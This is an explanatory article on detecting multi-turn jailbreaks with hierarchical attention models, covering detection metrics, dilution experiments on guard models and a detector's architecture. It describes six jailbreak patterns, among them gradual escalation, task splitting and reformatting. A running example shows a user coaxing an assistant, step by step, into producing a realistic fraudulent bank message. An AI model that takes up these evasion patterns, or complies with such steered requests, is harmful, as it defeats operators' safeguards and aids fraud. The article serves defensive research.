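# Hierarchical attention models for detecting jailbreak intent in long multi-turn conversations

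## What does a detector of multi-turn jailbreaks have to decide?

Chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude run on large language models, programs trained on large amounts of text to continue whatever text they receive. Developers also train these models to refuse some requests, such as requests for working malware. A jailbreak is an attempt to get the disallowed content anyway. Early jailbreaks usually fit into one message. A multi-turn jailbreak spreads the attempt over several turns, and the user steers the model a little with each message. A turn is one message by either the user or the assistant. *SafeDream* (Yan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) cites published success rates above 90% for such attacks, including 98% for one against GPT-4. GPT-4 dates from 2023, so the 98% figure explains why researchers took up the problem but is a poor guide to how well current assistants resist such attacks.

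Refusal training sometimes fails, so operators also run separate guard models, which classify text going into or out of an assistant as safe or unsafe. One design for long conversations is the hierarchical attention detector, which encodes each turn separately and then uses a second, small model to weigh the turns against one another. Hu, Salih and colleagues (2026) built and tested one at the security company Zscaler and described it in *Scalable Hierarchical Attention Transformers for Multi-Turn Jailbreak Detection in Long Conversations*.

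Suppose a user asks how banks word their messages to customers, then asks why people trust some messages and ignore others. The user then mentions a staff course on fraud and asks what fraudulent messages have in common. Next, the user asks for a sample and requests a series of small edits that together remove everything marking it as an exercise. Someone who really teaches such a course could send any one of these messages, so any sign of an attack would be in the direction of the conversation. But a real trainer might send nearly the same messages and stop two edits earlier, so the detector also has to avoid flagging some very similar conversations. Researchers call a harmless conversation that resembles an attack a hard negative.

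### Six ways to spread a request

The bank example combines two common patterns. In gradual escalation, the conversation begins on a harmless subject and each request goes slightly further than the last. A legitimising frame gives the request a respectable purpose or persona, such as journalism, scholarship or fiction. Hu and colleagues describe four more patterns. A user may persist after a refusal, repeating the request from new angles until the model complies. Task splitting divides a harmful goal into questions that are each innocent, so that only the combined answers are dangerous. In a late sudden insertion, a single adversarial message appears deep in an otherwise ordinary conversation. In reformatting, the user's final message asks the model to recast an earlier harmless discussion into a harmful form.

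These categories overlap, and other researchers divide them differently. *Does the Unsafe Gradient Survive a Conversation?* (2026) describes MHJ, a collection of 537 multi-turn jailbreaks written by people, whose taxonomy also includes obfuscation and echoing. The patterns are still useful to people, and apparently to models too. *Guarding the Guardrails* (2025) reports that GPT-5 detected jailbreaks better when its prompt included a taxonomy of techniques.

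A detector needs different evidence for different patterns. A sudden insertion leaves one bad message among many good ones, and the detector has to find it even though averaging over the conversation can hide it. Task splitting may leave no bad message at all, so the detector has to combine turns. With reformatting, the last message can mean almost nothing on its own, so the detector has to use the text it refers to as well.

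### The task in symbols

Hu and colleagues write a conversation of $T$ turns as

$$C = (x_1, x_2, \ldots, x_T), \qquad x_t = (r_t, u_t),$$

where $r_t$ is the role (user or assistant) and $u_t$ the text. The role matters because the same sentence can be a request when the user writes it and a harmful answer when the assistant does. The detector computes $p(C)$, its estimate of the probability that $C$ is a jailbreak, and flags the conversation if $p(C) \ge \tau$. The operator picks the threshold $\tau$. Lowering it catches more jailbreaks and also flags more harmless conversations.

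This much is enough for judging a finished conversation, as an operator would when auditing old logs. To warn during a conversation, the detector has to produce a score after every turn, using only what has happened so far. Write $C_{\le t}$ for the prefix that consists of the first $t$ turns, and $p_t = p(C_{\le t})$ for its score. The alarm sounds at

$$\hat{t} = \min\{t : p_t \ge \tau\},$$

with $\hat{t} = \infty$ if no score ever reaches the threshold.

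*DeepContext* (Albrethsen, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) shows such scores in a transcript of an escalation attack. The detector's risk scores for the first seven messages were about 0.11, 0.00, 0.01, 0.01, 0.15, 0.42 and 0.86, and the system blocked the conversation at the seventh. A threshold of 0.4 would have blocked it one message earlier, at the assistant's reply. A threshold of 0.1 would have blocked it at the opening message, on almost no evidence, and presumably would have blocked many innocent users too.

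The two tasks can produce different verdicts on the same conversation. Hu and colleagues use the score after the last turn to judge the whole conversation, so one whose score crosses the threshold at turn 5 but falls back below it by turn 9 would set off a live alarm but would not be flagged once finished. A live detector also has a new chance to make a mistake at every turn. In *Jailbreak Detection on Large Language Models via Contrastive Prototype Structures* (2026), a conversation counted as flagged if the alarm sounded at any turn. Under that rule, one baseline classifier flagged every conversation in the test, so it caught every attack but could not separate harmful conversations from harmless ones. The paper's own detector, which reads the user's accumulated messages, missed 4.23% of the harmful conversations and flagged 21.95% of the harmless ones. This is a large improvement, but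 still a lot of false alarms. Hu and colleagues make judging the finished conversation their main task and treat early warning as optional, so their headline accuracy does not measure how soon an alarm would sound.

### Attempted or successful?

Suppose a user spends ten messages trying to get malware from an assistant under different pretexts, and the assistant refuses every time. This conversation is positive if the label covers attempted jailbreaks, but negative if it covers only successful ones.

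Hu and colleagues note that data sets differ on this. Their own training data uses the success meaning, which labels a conversation a jailbreak if adversarial manipulation drew harmful content from the assistant in at least one turn, and safe otherwise. Under that rule, the conversation with ten refusals is safe. But when their detector runs, they drop the final assistant turn, following common moderation practice. If only that turn is harmful, the detector has to infer the jailbreak from the earlier turns. This is reasonable for a filter that must act before the reply goes out, but it means the detector must partly predict how the assistant will behave.

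Whether a detector should count failed attempts depends on its job. *JailbreaksOverTime* (Piet, Chow and colleagues, 2025), which covers only single-message jailbreaks, describes two detectors with different targets. The blocking detector must stop every successful jailbreak and may classify a failed attempt either way. The monitor searches for attacks that work, because those point to a weakness in the model. An operator who wants to find and ban persistent attackers would also care about failed attempts.

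The success label also requires a definition of success. Early studies counted an attack as successful if the reply did not open with a stock refusal phrase. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (2026) points out that such a reply may still contain nothing useful to the attacker, and that a classifier for harmful content is not enough either, because a reply can be toxic without answering the request, or answer it fully in neutral language. For conversations with several turns, the definition must also specify which replies to judge. Yan and colleagues list competing conventions, including counting a conversation as successful if a judge flags any one reply, and judging only the final reply.

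Their own solution is the compliance point $c$, the first turn at which at least two of three safety classifiers judge the assistant's reply harmful. From it they define the detection lead,

$$\text{Lead} = c - \hat{t},$$

which is positive when the alarm comes before the harmful reply. On their main data set their detector averaged a lead of 1.11 turns (they count a user message and its reply as one turn). When they moved the compliance point to the first reply that any one of the three classifiers flagged, the same detector's lead became −1.53, which is to say that it now warned too late on average. When they required all three to agree, the lead rose to 1.54. Their detector kept its advantage over the rivals they retested at every setting, so the ranking looks fairly solid. The claim that it warns before the harm is much less so. It's also a little awkward that each of the three classifiers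 read one reply at a time, without the conversation around it, given that the whole problem is about harm that single messages do not reveal.

### Tokens, encoders and attention

Before a neural network can process text, software splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a list of numbers, or vector, for each one. This vector is the token's embedding. An encoder is a network that takes the vectors for a whole passage and, in each of its layers, adjusts them based on one another, so "charge" gets different numbers in a passage about batteries than in one about a trial. Each vector in the encoder that Hu and colleagues use has 768 numbers.

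The revising works through attention. For the token under revision, the network computes a query vector. For every token it could draw on, it computes a key vector and a value vector. It obtains all of these by multiplying the current vectors by matrices that it learned in training. The query's dot product with each key gives a score $s_i$, which is high when the two match, and the softmax function turns the scores into weights:

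$$w_i = \frac{e^{s_i}}{\sum_j e^{s_j}}.$$

The weights are positive and add up to one, and the result is the weighted average of the value vectors. For many queries at once, the operation is $\mathrm{softmax}(QK^\top/\sqrt{d_k})\,V$, where the rows of $Q$, $K$ and $V$ are the queries, keys and values. Dividing by $\sqrt{d_k}$, where $d_k$ is the number of entries in a key vector, keeps vectors with many entries from producing extreme scores.

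If three items have scores of 0, 0 and 2, their exponentials are 1, 1 and about 7.39, so their weights are roughly 0.11, 0.11 and 0.79. If the items' values were 0.1, 0.1 and 0.9, attention would return about 0.73, while an ordinary average would return 0.37. Attention can therefore preserve one strong signal among weak ones, provided that training has taught the network to give that item a high score. The same arithmetic works whether the items are tokens or vectors that each represent a whole turn, and hierarchical detectors depend on this.

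In self-attention, the queries, keys and values all come from the same sequence. In cross-attention, the queries come from one sequence and the keys and values from another, which lets a model update the vectors of the first sequence with information from the second.

A classifier needs one vector that represents the whole passage. A common way to get one is to put an artificial token at the front, called CLS for "classification". This token has no meaning of its own. Attention combines information from the other tokens into its vector, and training adjusts how this happens so that the vector is useful for classification. A final layer turns the vector into one score for "safe" and one for "jailbreak", and another softmax turns the two scores into probabilities.

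### Counting the mistakes

Here are invented results for a detector on 1,000 conversations.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbreak | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Harmless | 45 | 855 | 900 |

Recall is the share of jailbreak conversations that the detector flags, here 80 of 100, or 80%. Some papers instead report the share it misses, the false-negative rate, which is 20% here. The false-positive rate (FPR) is the share of harmless conversations that it flags, 45 of 900, or 5%. Precision is the share of flagged conversations that are jailbreaks, 80 of 125, or 64%. The F1 score combines precision $P$ and recall $R$ as $2PR/(P+R)$, which gives 0.71 here and drops sharply when either is low. Accuracy is 93.5%, which is less impressive than it sounds because a detector that never flagged anything would reach 90%.

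Recall and FPR each use only one row of the table, so they do not depend on how common jailbreaks are, but precision does. If the same detector runs on 100,000 conversations, 100 of them jailbreaks, its 5% FPR produces 4,995 false alarms against 80 correct ones, a precision of about 1.6%. F1 also drops sharply, so F1 scores from test sets with different shares of jailbreaks are not directly comparable.

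All these figures are measured at a single threshold. The area under the ROC curve (AUC) summarizes performance across all thresholds. The curve plots recall against FPR as the threshold changes, and the area under it equals the probability that a randomly chosen jailbreak scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless conversation, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. However, AUC includes thresholds no operator would use. Piet and colleagues reason that harmless requests far outnumber attacks in real traffic, so they measure recall at a very low fixed FPR. Their baseline detector missed 2% of jailbreaks at an FPR of 1% and about 4% at an FPR of 0.1%.

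Detectors used for live warning can also be measured by the mean number of turns to detection, the average of $\hat{t}$ over jailbreak conversations. Missed conversations have no alarm turn and are left out of the average, so a detector that catches only blatant attacks can look fast. In a comparison by Albrethsen and colleagues, the guard model Qwen3Guard took 3.12 turns on average and their own detector took 4.24, but Qwen3Guard's recall was only 0.36, against 0.83 for theirs, and they suspect that it mostly caught the obvious cases. The mean also mixes attacks that take three turns with attacks that take thirty. Detection lead handles this better because it counts back from the harmful reply, but it requires someone to have decided which reply that was.

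## Why do flat classifiers miss intent spread over a long dialogue?

A flat classifier reads its input as one undivided sequence of tokens. That input may be a single turn, a window of recent turns or the whole conversation. A classifier that scores each turn alone misses the pattern that connects the turns. A window or a token limit drops the early turns once the conversation outgrows it. A classifier that receives the whole conversation has all the evidence, but the harmful part may be a small share of the text. Its signal weakens as the harmless text around it grows, an effect researchers call dilution.

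Distinguishing these failures matters because their remedies conflict. Adding text helps a detector that lacks the other turns but can worsen dilution, which calls for less text or a better way of reading it.

### Scoring one turn at a time

A turn-level classifier computes the score for turn $t$ from that turn alone, $s_t = f(x_t)$. In the bank example, a request to make the sample message look less like an exercise therefore gets the same score whether a trainer or a fraudster sends it. A threshold low enough to catch the fraudster also raises a false alarm on the trainer, while a higher one misses the attack.

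In the experiment that tests this most directly, it appeared mostly as false alarms. *Jailbreak Detection on Large Language Models via Contrastive Prototype Structures* runs the same detector, called JDPI, with and without the earlier messages. JDPI uses an encoder that its developers trained to place harmful and harmless texts far apart. They then grouped the examples of each class into clusters and kept the centre of each cluster as a prototype. For a new text, JDPI measures the distance $d_h$ to the nearest harmful prototype and the distance $d_b$ to the nearest harmless one, and computes

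$$p = \frac{e^{-d_h/T}}{e^{-d_h/T} + e^{-d_b/T}},$$

where the constant $T$ controls how sharply the score reacts to a difference in distance.

The test set has 896 conversations from TomGibbs, a collection of multi-turn jailbreaks in which the user disguises words with a substitution cipher and spreads the instructions over several messages. The set includes 568 attacks, 168 completely harmless conversations, and 160 hard negatives, which use harmful or toxic vocabulary for a harmless goal. The collection contains only the user's messages. At every turn, JDPI scored either the current message alone or all the user's messages so far. As before, one alarm at any turn was enough to flag the conversation.

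| Input at each turn | Accuracy | Attacks missed | FPR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current message only | 77.2% | 6.3% | 51.2% |
| All user messages so far | 89.3% | 4.2% | 22.0% |

With the history, JDPI caught attacks in 12 more conversations and raised false alarms on 96 fewer than with the current message alone. The current message was enough to catch almost 94% of the attacks, probably because the any-turn rule gives a detector a new chance at each message and because a fragment of a cipher looks odd by itself. But without the history, JDPI also flagged 48 of the completely harmless conversations, and with it, none. The history removed only some of the false alarms on the hard negatives, which fell from 120 to 72.

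The paper repeats the comparison at six stages of the encoder's training. At the first stage, JDPI flagged every conversation with either input. At the other five, adding the history raised accuracy by 9 to 13 points and lowered the FPR each time, but the share of missed attacks fell at three stages and rose at two. The reduction in false alarms therefore looks reliable, while the small improvement in recall doesn't. The paper's baseline classifier flagged every conversation with either input at five of the six stages. At the remaining stage, adding the history raised its accuracy from 70.5% to 87.6%.

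The comparison probably favours classifying the accumulated history somewhat. JDPI's developers chose its threshold on prompts that contain the whole request, and accumulated messages come to resemble such a prompt while a single fragment doesn't. A threshold chosen for single messages might have narrowed the gap. The attacks also split tasks rather mechanically, so that the detector has to reassemble a request. They are weaker evidence about how detectors handle a user who gradually persuades an assistant to do something.

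### Losing the early turns

A window of $k$ turns gives the classifier only $x_{t-k+1}, \ldots, x_t$. If $k = 5$ and an attack takes ten turns, no window contains both the opening and the final request. A token limit has the same effect, and a few long messages can use it up. Albrethsen and colleagues argue that existing detectors miss attacks that run longer than the window, and that small encoders have room for only a couple of turns.

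The reasoning is sound, but they did not test it by varying the length of the attacks or of the window. The comparison they did run suggests the opposite. They gave four general-purpose or guard models either the full conversation or only its last five turns, on a test set of 210 multi-turn jailbreaks and 800 harmless conversations. With the shorter input, F1 scores rose from 0.42 to 0.51 for Llama Guard 4, from 0.58 to 0.65 for GPT-5 nano and from 0.65 to 0.67 for Granite Guardian. Qwen3Guard scored 0.51 either way.

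Albrethsen and colleagues attribute this to dilution. They may be right, but they report only F1 for the full-context runs, so it is unclear whether the longer input caused more missed attacks or more false alarms. The difference for Granite Guardian is small enough to be noise. The researchers also work for Highflame, which developed a competing detector, so they had some interest in showing that large guard models handle long conversations badly.

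The result also doesn't show that early turns are useless. The jailbreaks had a median length of seven turns, so for about half of them the window dropped at most two turns. It may have dropped useful context from the longest attack, which ran to 49 turns, without much effect on the score for the whole set. The comparison measures the net effect of losing early turns and processing less text, and for Llama Guard 4 and GPT-5 nano the benefit of shorter text outweighed the loss of early turns.

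This result doesn't conflict with the JDPI result either. JDPI improved when its input grew from one message to several, whereas these models stayed level or got worse when theirs grew from five turns to the whole conversation. The detectors also differ, since the JDPI developers had trained theirs on examples from the same collection, while Albrethsen and colleagues used the other four as released.

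### Hiding one harmful passage in a long text

To show that dilution is a cause, an experiment has to vary the amount of harmless text while keeping the harmful text fixed, and rule out length itself as the cause. Chen, Wu and Hu (2026) did both in *LongGuard*. They collected short user prompts and assistant replies from 17 safety benchmarks, each already labelled safe or unsafe. They then placed each one inside a longer neutral text, where the guard model had to find it.

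In the main design, Benign-Fill, the researchers surrounded the needle with text from English Wikipedia, after discarding every chunk that any of several guard models marked unsafe. They repeatedly doubled the total length from 256 to 32,768 words and placed the needle at the start, at the end or at one of three points between. The filler was either random or related to the needle's subject. This produced 30,400 test inputs.

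In Benign-Fill, the harmful needle's share of the text shrinks as the text grows, so this design alone can't separate the effect of dilution from the effect of length. The second design, Needle-Repeat, instead fills the space with copies of the needle, which makes the input just as long but entirely harmful. If length were the only problem, recall would fall equally in both designs.

The study tested 13 guard models, two of them in both a strict and a loose mode. The averages here use the strict mode for those two. On Benign-Fill, which adds harmless filler, average recall fell from 76.0% at 256 words to 25.1% at 32,768, a drop of about 51 points. On Needle-Repeat, which has no harmless filler, it fell from 85.4% to 67.5% over the same range, a drop of about 18 points.

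Subtracting the two suggests that dilution accounts for a drop of about 33 points, but this estimate is rough. A text of 32,768 words can hold hundreds of copies of a short needle, and each copy gives the guard another chance to detect the harm, so repetition may hide some of the effect of length alone. Still, the result is hard to explain without a large effect of dilution. The results by needle share also support this explanation, since the guards flagged 73.7% of harmful prompts when the needle made up at least half of the words and 31.7% when it made up less than half a percent.

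The guards also erred mainly by judging unsafe inputs to be safe. The share of safe inputs that they correctly passed changed by only 1.3 points on average, so they had not simply become erratic.

The averages conceal large differences between models. The table gives recall on Benign-Fill for six of them, in percent.

| Guard model | 256 words | 1,024 words | 4,096 words | 32,768 words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
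| GPT-OSS-SafeGuard | 83.7 | 81.6 | 81.3 | 68.9 |
| PolyGuard | 91.9 | 89.2 | 87.0 | 50.3 |
| Qwen3Guard-Gen (strict) | 87.9 | 84.6 | 80.0 | 33.5 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 66.1 | 37.7 | 25.9 | 14.5 |
| Llama Guard 4 | 55.5 | 25.1 | 9.1 | 7.3 |
| WildGuard | 86.4 | 76.3 | 13.7 | 0.1 |

WildGuard lost 86 points and GPT-OSS-SafeGuard lost about 15. WildGuard's drop is partly due to a different fault. At the greatest length, about 40% of its outputs contained no readable verdict, and the researchers counted those as wrong.

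The 4,096-word column is more relevant to chat than the last one, because 32,768 words is the length of a novella. At 4,096 words, the first three guards in the table had lost at most eight points, while the other three had lost 40 or more. All six are flat classifiers, so being flat does not by itself make a detector fail at this length. Writing out reasoning before the verdict doesn't seem to explain why some guards do better, since GuardReasoner and NVIDIA's reasoning guard both do this and lost 44 and 63 points over the full range. Chen and colleagues note that developers train guards almost entirely on short text, so it is unclear how much of the loss training on longer text would remove.

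Because Wikipedia articles are not much like conversation, Chen and colleagues also ran a smaller test of six of the guards, using real chats between users and assistants as filler. Average recall was 68.7% at 256 words, 44.0% at 2,048 and 27.3% at 32,768, so harmful passages were no easier to detect in chats than in Wikipedia text. This makes the result more relevant to long dialogues, but the chats came from other people, covered other subjects and did not lead up to the harmful passage. In a real attack, the harmless turns are often on the same subject as the harmful one. In the main experiment, recall was 2 to 4 points higher with filler on a related subject than with random filler, so dilution may be slightly milder in a coherent dialogue than in these tests.

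Recall was also higher when the needle was at either end of the text than when it was in the middle, and for prompts this gap grew from about 7 points at 256 words to 31 at 16,384. A flat classifier can therefore classify two conversations differently when they contain the same turns in a different order, even if the order doesn't change the meaning.

### From attention to the verdict

Chen and colleagues then studied attention in six of the guards. These guards are language models that give a verdict by predicting the next word, such as "safe" or "unsafe". They compute this prediction at the last token of the input, so the researchers measured how much of that token's attention went to the needle, to the filler and to the fixed instructions around them. The researchers averaged the results over all layers and all heads, which are the attention operations that run in parallel within each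 layer.

As the text grew 128-fold, from 256 to 32,768 words, the share of attention on the needle fell by a factor of 3.0 to 5.1, depending on the guard. Softmax weights add up to one, so any attention the filler gains must come from other parts of the text. Recall collapsed even though the needle received far more attention than an even spread over the words would have given it.

The next measurement concerns the raw scores, or logits, that the model gives to possible next words before softmax turns them into probabilities. The researchers computed

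$$m = \ell(\text{unsafe}) - \ell(\text{safe}),$$

where $\ell$ is the logit of the word in brackets. The guard answers "unsafe" when the margin $m$ is positive. If these were the only two possible words, the probability of "unsafe" would be $1/(1+e^{-m})$, so a margin of 2 would give 0.88 and a margin of −1 would give 0.27. On harmful inputs, the average margin shrank in all six guards as the filler grew, and for several guards many of the inputs ended up below zero. With Needle-Repeat, most of the guards kept their margins or even increased them.

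Attention, margin and recall might fall together only because each depends on length. To check this, the researchers averaged each measure for each guard at each length, which gave 48 sets of values, and removed the part that length could predict. The remaining values were still correlated, at 0.65 between attention and margin and 0.83 between margin and recall. The researchers say this is consistent with a causal chain but doesn't prove one, which seems right, since some other property of the guards could drive all three.

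Changing the model's inputs or its internal weights gives better evidence of cause. In one experiment on texts of at least 8,192 words, the researchers blocked the guards' access to everything except the needle and the fixed instructions. Recall rose from 47.8% to 70.2%. When they left an equal amount of random filler visible instead of the needle, recall fell to 24.0%. Shortening the input therefore isn't enough unless it keeps the harmful passage. Even with the needle hidden, the guards labeled about a quarter of the inputs "unsafe", so some of the original 47.8% may not have depended on the needle either.

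In another experiment, they selected the 5% of heads that most consistently favoured the needle over the filler, and multiplied those heads' attention to the needle. Factors of 2, 4 and 8 raised recall by 1.5, 3.8 and 6.4 points respectively. The same change to randomly chosen heads did not help. This supports the claim that weak attention to the needle causes some of the misses. But even the eightfold boost recovered less than a third as much recall as hiding the filler did, so most of the loss either happens elsewhere in the network or needs a broader change to repair.

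Both interventions require someone to mark the harmful passage in advance, so they are diagnostic tools. The researchers' simplest practical remedy is to split the text into short chunks and have the guard score each one, which works only if at least one chunk looks harmful by itself.

### Many harmful sentences instead of one

Unlike a needle in a haystack, intent spread over a dialogue leaves evidence in several places. Ghorbanpour and Fraser (2025) tested a closer case in *Evaluating the Sensitivity of LLMs to Harmful Contents in Long Input*. They gave a model a numbered list of unrelated sentences, some of them toxic, offensive or hateful, and asked it for the numbers of the harmful ones. To test dilution, they kept the number of harmful sentences fixed and added harmless ones, up to a list of 200. Recall and precision both fell for all three models tested, which were general models with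 7 or 8 billion parameters from the Llama, Qwen and Mistral families. So dilution affects a flat reader even when the harm is scattered over the input.

In a long list, the models flagged close to the right number of sentences but often picked the wrong ones. This finding is less worrying for jailbreak detection than it first appears, because a detector can judge a whole conversation without locating every harmful turn. A model that finds three of ten harmful sentences has enough evidence to flag the conversation.

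Ghorbanpour and Fraser also had the models judge each sentence alone. On the toxic comments, Llama 3 then found 98.4% of the toxic sentences, but only 28.4% of the sentences it flagged were toxic. JDPI had the same problem with single messages, catching most attacks but also raising many false alarms. The cause can't be quite the same, because the sentences in these lists were unrelated to each other. Ghorbanpour and Fraser suggest that a list helps the model estimate how many sentences are likely to be harmful. If so, some of the benefit of context may come from comparing a message with other text, even when that text doesn't clarify what the message means.

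When Qwen 2.5 judged sentences one at a time, it caught 86.6% of the explicitly offensive ones but 59.1% of the implicitly offensive ones. However, annotators had applied even the implicit labels to individual sentences.

### When no passage is harmful

Every harmful needle in LongGuard is a text that a benchmark labels unsafe on its own. How well the results apply to jailbreaks depends on the pattern of attack. Harmful text inserted suddenly late in a conversation is very close to the experiment. A user who repeats a refused request from new angles produces something more like Needle-Repeat, where the amount of harmful text grows in proportion to the length, so dilution should hurt detection less.

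Gradual escalation and task splitting don't fit the pattern of one harmful message buried in filler, because no single message contains the whole intent. If a guard saw only one message of the bank conversation, with the rest hidden as Chen and colleagues hid the filler, its recall would probably fall because it would then be a turn-level classifier.

Dilution may not be the right word for a case like the bank conversation. Almost every turn contributes to the attack, so the relevant share of the text stays high however long the conversation runs. A flat classifier could still miss the attack because it was trained to recognize harmful passages and would find none. LongGuard offers no evidence about that failure, and more attention to any one message would not fix it.

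If the same turns were scattered through a week of ordinary office work, dilution could be worse than in a needle-in-a-haystack test, because the detector needs several weak pieces of evidence at once. If it needed four pieces and detected each independently with probability 0.8, it would find all four only $0.8^4 \approx 0.41$ of the time. This figure only illustrates how small losses can compound, since real pieces of evidence are not independent and a detector may manage with three.

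Flat classifiers can also miss context that shows a conversation is harmless. Lu, Cheng and colleagues (2025) report in *LongSafety* that existing safety evaluators may judge a reply unsafe because it repeats attack methods from a long document, even when it does so to explain the defences. A flat classifier could wrongly flag someone teaching a fraud-prevention course for the same reason.

A direct test of whether harmless text dilutes distributed intent would start from attacks in which no single message is harmful, then add harmless turns in controlled amounts while keeping the original turns in order. LongGuard and the study by Ghorbanpour and Fraser control the amount of harmless text but use self-contained harmful content. The TomGibbs replay uses distributed instructions but adds no filler. Albrethsen and colleagues come closest to real attacks, but they change only how much of each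 conversation the model receives, so their result doesn't show which of the dropped turns mattered.

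## How does a hierarchical attention detector reach a verdict?

Hu and colleagues' detector has two levels. A turn encoder converts each message into vectors separately. A conversation module then compares the messages and produces the verdict.

Suppose the bank conversation has reached eleven turns, with the user writing the odd-numbered ones. The user asks how banks write to customers (turn 1) and why people trust some messages (turn 3), mentions the staff course (turn 5), requests a sample (turn 7) and then asks for two edits (turns 9 and 11). The detector has to score the conversation before the assistant answers turn 11.

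### Encoding each turn alone

The software puts a marker for the role in front of each turn's text, splits the result into tokens and keeps at most 256 of them. The turn encoder $E$ then computes one vector per token:

$$E(r_t, u_t) = (h_{t,1}, h_{t,2}, \ldots, h_{t,n_t}), \qquad n_t \le 256.$$

Here $r_t$ is the role and $u_t$ the text of turn $t$. The turn has $n_t$ tokens, and the vector of token $i$, $h_{t,i}$, is a list of 768 numbers. The first token is artificial, like the CLS token, and its vector serves as the summary of the turn, $g_t = h_{t,1}$. The detector also keeps the vectors of the other tokens because the upper level uses them.

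The encoder is multilingual E5-base, a 12-layer model from Microsoft that covers 100 languages. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Multilingual E5 Text Embeddings*, describe how they trained it. They started from an existing multilingual encoder and used about a billion pairs of related texts, such as a title and its article, a question and its answer, or a Reddit comment and the reply to it. For a text $a$ with partner $b$, this kind of training minimises

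$$-\log \frac{e^{\mathrm{sim}(a,b)/\kappa}}{\sum_{b'} e^{\mathrm{sim}(a,b')/\kappa}},$$

where $\mathrm{sim}$ measures how similar two vectors are, $\kappa$ is a small constant, and the sum runs over the true partner and the partners of the other texts in the same batch. The expression is small when $a$ is much closer to its own partner than to the rest. A second round used about 1.6 million pairs from labelled data sets.

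This training groups texts by topic rather than by harm, so a fraudster's sample message and a trainer's should end up close together. On a benchmark of toxic comments, the base model scored 69.8 out of 100, so the model needs further training before its vectors can support a good harm detector.

The choice of summary vector is another reason for further training. In the usage instructions on Hugging Face's model page, *Multilingual-E5-base*, the summary is the average of all the token vectors. Hu and colleagues instead use the first token's vector, and E5's original training presumably did less to make that vector a good summary.

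No information passes between turns at this level, so a classifier that used only $g_{11}$ would be a turn-level classifier and couldn't catch the bank conversation. The separation also prevents harmless text in other turns from diluting the summary. Scoring a long text in chunks, as Chen and colleagues suggest, has the same benefit but has no step that relates the chunks to one another.

The limit of 256 tokens is a choice, since the encoder can accept up to 512. Turns in the test set average roughly 210 tokens. Many user messages will fit, but the detector probably loses part of many long assistant replies.

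### Relating the turns to one another

The conversation module receives the eleven summaries and one additional vector, the conversation token, which plays the same part for the conversation as CLS does for a passage. Its starting vectors are

$$z_0 = c, \qquad z_t = g_t + e_t + \rho_{r_t} \quad (t = 1, \ldots, T),$$

where $c$ is the learned vector of the conversation token, $e_t$ is a learned vector for position $t$, and $\rho_{r_t}$ is a learned vector for the role of whoever wrote the turn.

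The detector needs the position vectors because attention itself ignores order. Without them, shuffling the turns would not change the verdict. If the bank conversation were reversed, so that it opened with a sample fraudulent message and moved on to how real banks earn trust, it would contain much the same material but look a lot more like teaching.

The module then revises these vectors in a stack of layers. The paper's text gives four layers while its table of settings gives three. Four is almost certainly right for the main result, because its recall and FPR match those of the four-layer version in the paper's own comparison of depths. Each layer follows the pattern of a standard transformer decoder. Leaving out the steps that rescale the numbers, one layer computes

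$$A = Z + \mathrm{SelfAtt}(Z),$$
$$B = A + \mathrm{CrossAtt}(A, H),$$
$$Z' = B + \mathrm{FF}(B).$$

The rows of $Z$ are the current vectors $z_0, \ldots, z_T$, and $H$ contains the token vectors of all turns. $\mathrm{FF}$ is a small network that processes each row separately. Each step adds its result to the old vectors, so information from earlier steps can remain. The output $Z'$ is the input to the next layer.

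Self-attention is the first point at which turns can affect one another. The calculation is the same as for tokens, except that each item is now a whole turn. If $q_i$ is the query of turn $i$ and $k_j$ the key of turn $j$, the weight that turn $i$ gives to turn $j$ is

$$\alpha_{ij} = \frac{\exp(q_i^\top k_j/\sqrt{d_k})}{\sum_{m=0}^{T} \exp(q_i^\top k_m/\sqrt{d_k})}.$$

In the bank conversation, the query from turn 11 might match the keys of turns 7 and 9. The revised vector for turn 11 could then represent something like "another edit that makes the sample look less like an exercise", which no summary from the turn encoder can do. The same operation could link a request to an earlier refusal of it, or link the parts of a split task. Each layer has eight attention heads with their own matrices, so it can detect several kinds of relation at once. With more than one layer, the module can also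 compare these relations, for example to detect that the edits all go in the same direction.

The self-attention is two-way, so a turn's vector can draw on later turns as well as earlier ones. In the language models behind most chat assistants, a token can draw only on what comes before it. Two-way attention lets the vector for turn 1, the harmless question about how banks write, change once turn 11 has given the question a more worrying meaning. It also means that the module has to revise the vectors of all the turns whenever a new message arrives in a live conversation, although it can reuse the turn encoder's results for old messages.

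### Going back to the words

A summary has 768 numbers, while the token vectors of a full turn have $256 \times 768$, or nearly 200,000, so much of the detail is gone by the time self-attention compares the summaries. The summary of turn 9 may show that the user wants changes to a sample but not which words the user wants removed, and those words are the evidence in this conversation.

Cross-attention gives the upper level access to them. Its queries come from the vectors that self-attention has just revised, and its keys and values come from the token vectors:

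$$\beta_{i,(t,m)} = \frac{\exp(\tilde q_i^\top \tilde k_{t,m}/\sqrt{d_k})}{\sum_{t',m'} \exp(\tilde q_i^\top \tilde k_{t',m'}/\sqrt{d_k})}.$$

Here $\tilde q_i$ is the query from position $i$ of the conversation module, and $\tilde k_{t,m}$ is the key of token $m$ in turn $t$. The tildes show that this step has its own learned matrices. The sum covers every token the detector has kept, up to 6,144.

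Each token vector still contains information only from its own turn, but the query now includes information from other turns. After self-attention has connected the edit in turn 9 to the sample in turn 8, the query from turn 9 can pick out the words in the sample that the edit removes. Detecting the reformatting pattern requires the same ability. If the user's last message says only to rewrite "the above" as instructions, self-attention on the summaries can show that the message depends on an earlier turn, and cross-attention can then retrieve that turn's content. Cross-attention can also let a single bad phrase in a long message affect the verdict if the summary has lost it.

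### From many vectors to one probability

After the last layer, the module combines its vectors into one by attentive pooling. Ilse, Tomczak and Welling (2018), in *Attention-based Deep Multiple Instance Learning*, give a standard form of it:

$$v = \sum_k a_k z_k, \qquad a_k = \frac{\exp(w^\top \tanh(V z_k))}{\sum_j \exp(w^\top \tanh(V z_j))}.$$

The matrix $V$ and the vector $w$ are learned, and $\tanh$ maps every number to between −1 and 1. Each $a_k$ is the share of the final vector that comes from $z_k$. With mean pooling, all the shares would be equal, and one important turn among 24 would contribute about 4%. With attention, the network can learn to give that turn a much larger share.

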